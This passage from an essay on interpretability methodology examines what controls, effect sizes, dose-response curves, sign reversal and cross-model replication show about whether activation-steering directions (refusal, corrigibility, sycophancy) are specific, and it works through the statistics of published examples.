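Papers that use more controls don't necessarily make stronger claims either. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal" without comparing it with any other ablated direction. Raj describes the results from 20 controls per family as descriptive, and Luo and colleagues, who used 320 controls, report that they failed to establish their claim. "Necessary" and "sufficient" fit what happened when Arditi and colleagues removed and added the direction, but would mislead a reader who took them to mean that no other direction could do the same.

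### What informal evidence adds

Many steering papers rely on evidence that doesn't involve ranking the target direction among control directions. Some of this evidence is strong, but each kind is too narrow to establish that an effect is specific to the target direction or that the direction represents a particular concept.

When ablation cuts refusals from 95% to 1%, sampling error is an implausible explanation. A small mismatch in strength between the tested direction and its controls is also unlikely to account for all of an effect that large. But the size of an effect doesn't identify its cause. Turner and colleagues built a vector from meaningless letters, with no concept behind it, and it dramatically changed GPT-2-XL's syntax.

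A dose-response curve shows how the behaviour changes as the coefficient grows. If the effect rises steadily over several strengths, it probably isn't an accident of one setting or a bug that leaves the coefficient unused. The curve can also show where steering starts to do harm. When Li and colleagues increased the coefficient α, their score first rose and then fell.

For small pushes, the effect of almost any direction is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so a random direction also has a smooth dose-response curve, usually with a much smaller slope. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that a vector is special, and its slope needs to be compared with the slopes for control directions. Measuring one vector at ten strengths still tests only one direction.

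Reversing the vector can separate a directed effect from general disruption. If E(c) is the effect at coefficient c, the part that changes sign with the vector is

[E(c) − E(−c)]/2

and the part that doesn't is

[E(c) + E(−c)]/2

Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector, which makes Llama 2 13B Chat more willing to accept correction, changed the probability of the answer matching that behavior by +0.26 when added and −0.12 when subtracted. Half the difference between these changes, 0.19, is the part that reverses with the vector's sign, and their average, 0.07, is the part that doesn't. For sycophancy, the changes were −0.03 and −0.07, so the part that reverses is only 0.02, smaller in size than the part that doesn't, −0.05. General disruption alone can explain most of the sycophancy result but not the corrigibility result.

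However, a random direction's effect also tends to reverse with its sign. For any vector v, at most one of v and −v can raise the behaviour when added and lower it when subtracted, so a random direction has at most a 50% chance of showing this predicted pattern. Without a system prompt, six of the seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat showed it. If the seven vectors were independent random directions, the probability of at least six showing it would be at most 8/128, or about 0.06. The reversals alone are therefore modest evidence that the vectors are better than random ones. The sizes of the effects are more convincing, but judging them requires knowing how large the effects of random vectors are.

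Replicating a result across models ensures that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, and can also make up for a small number of controls. Suppose Arditi and colleagues had ablated one control direction in each of their 13 models, and the target direction had outperformed the control every time. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of this under the null hypothesis would be 1/2¹³, or about 0.0001. With five models and one control each, it would be about 0.03. Such results would be evidence about the method as a whole, not about the direction in any particular model.

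When Turner and colleagues repeated their examples in Llama 13B, the anger vector no longer made the text angry, and a vector meant to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed. More controls in GPT-2-XL could not have revealed these failures. But a replication that uses the same contrast prompts repeats any flaw in them, so an effect due to wording could appear in all 13 models.

Exploratory work needs fewer controls. Turner and colleagues found most of their prompt pairs within minutes, and running 19 controls for every idea would have slowed them down without helping them decide what to try next. Their main table of examples includes 11 of the 12 vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability. Such a table shows that some vectors have striking effects, but not how often a new vector will work or how many random vectors would look striking after the same amount of searching. To make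 those claims, a researcher can pick a promising vector from the exploration, fix its settings and test it against controls on new prompts.

If the aim is only to improve a model, comparing steering with another method may be more useful than comparing it with control directions. Li and colleagues also compared steering with giving the model a few example questions and answers. The examples alone raised the score from 30.5% to 49.5%, steering alone raised it to 43.5%, and the two together raised it to 51.4%. These figures are useful to someone who wants truthful answers, but they don't show whether the steering direction represents truth.
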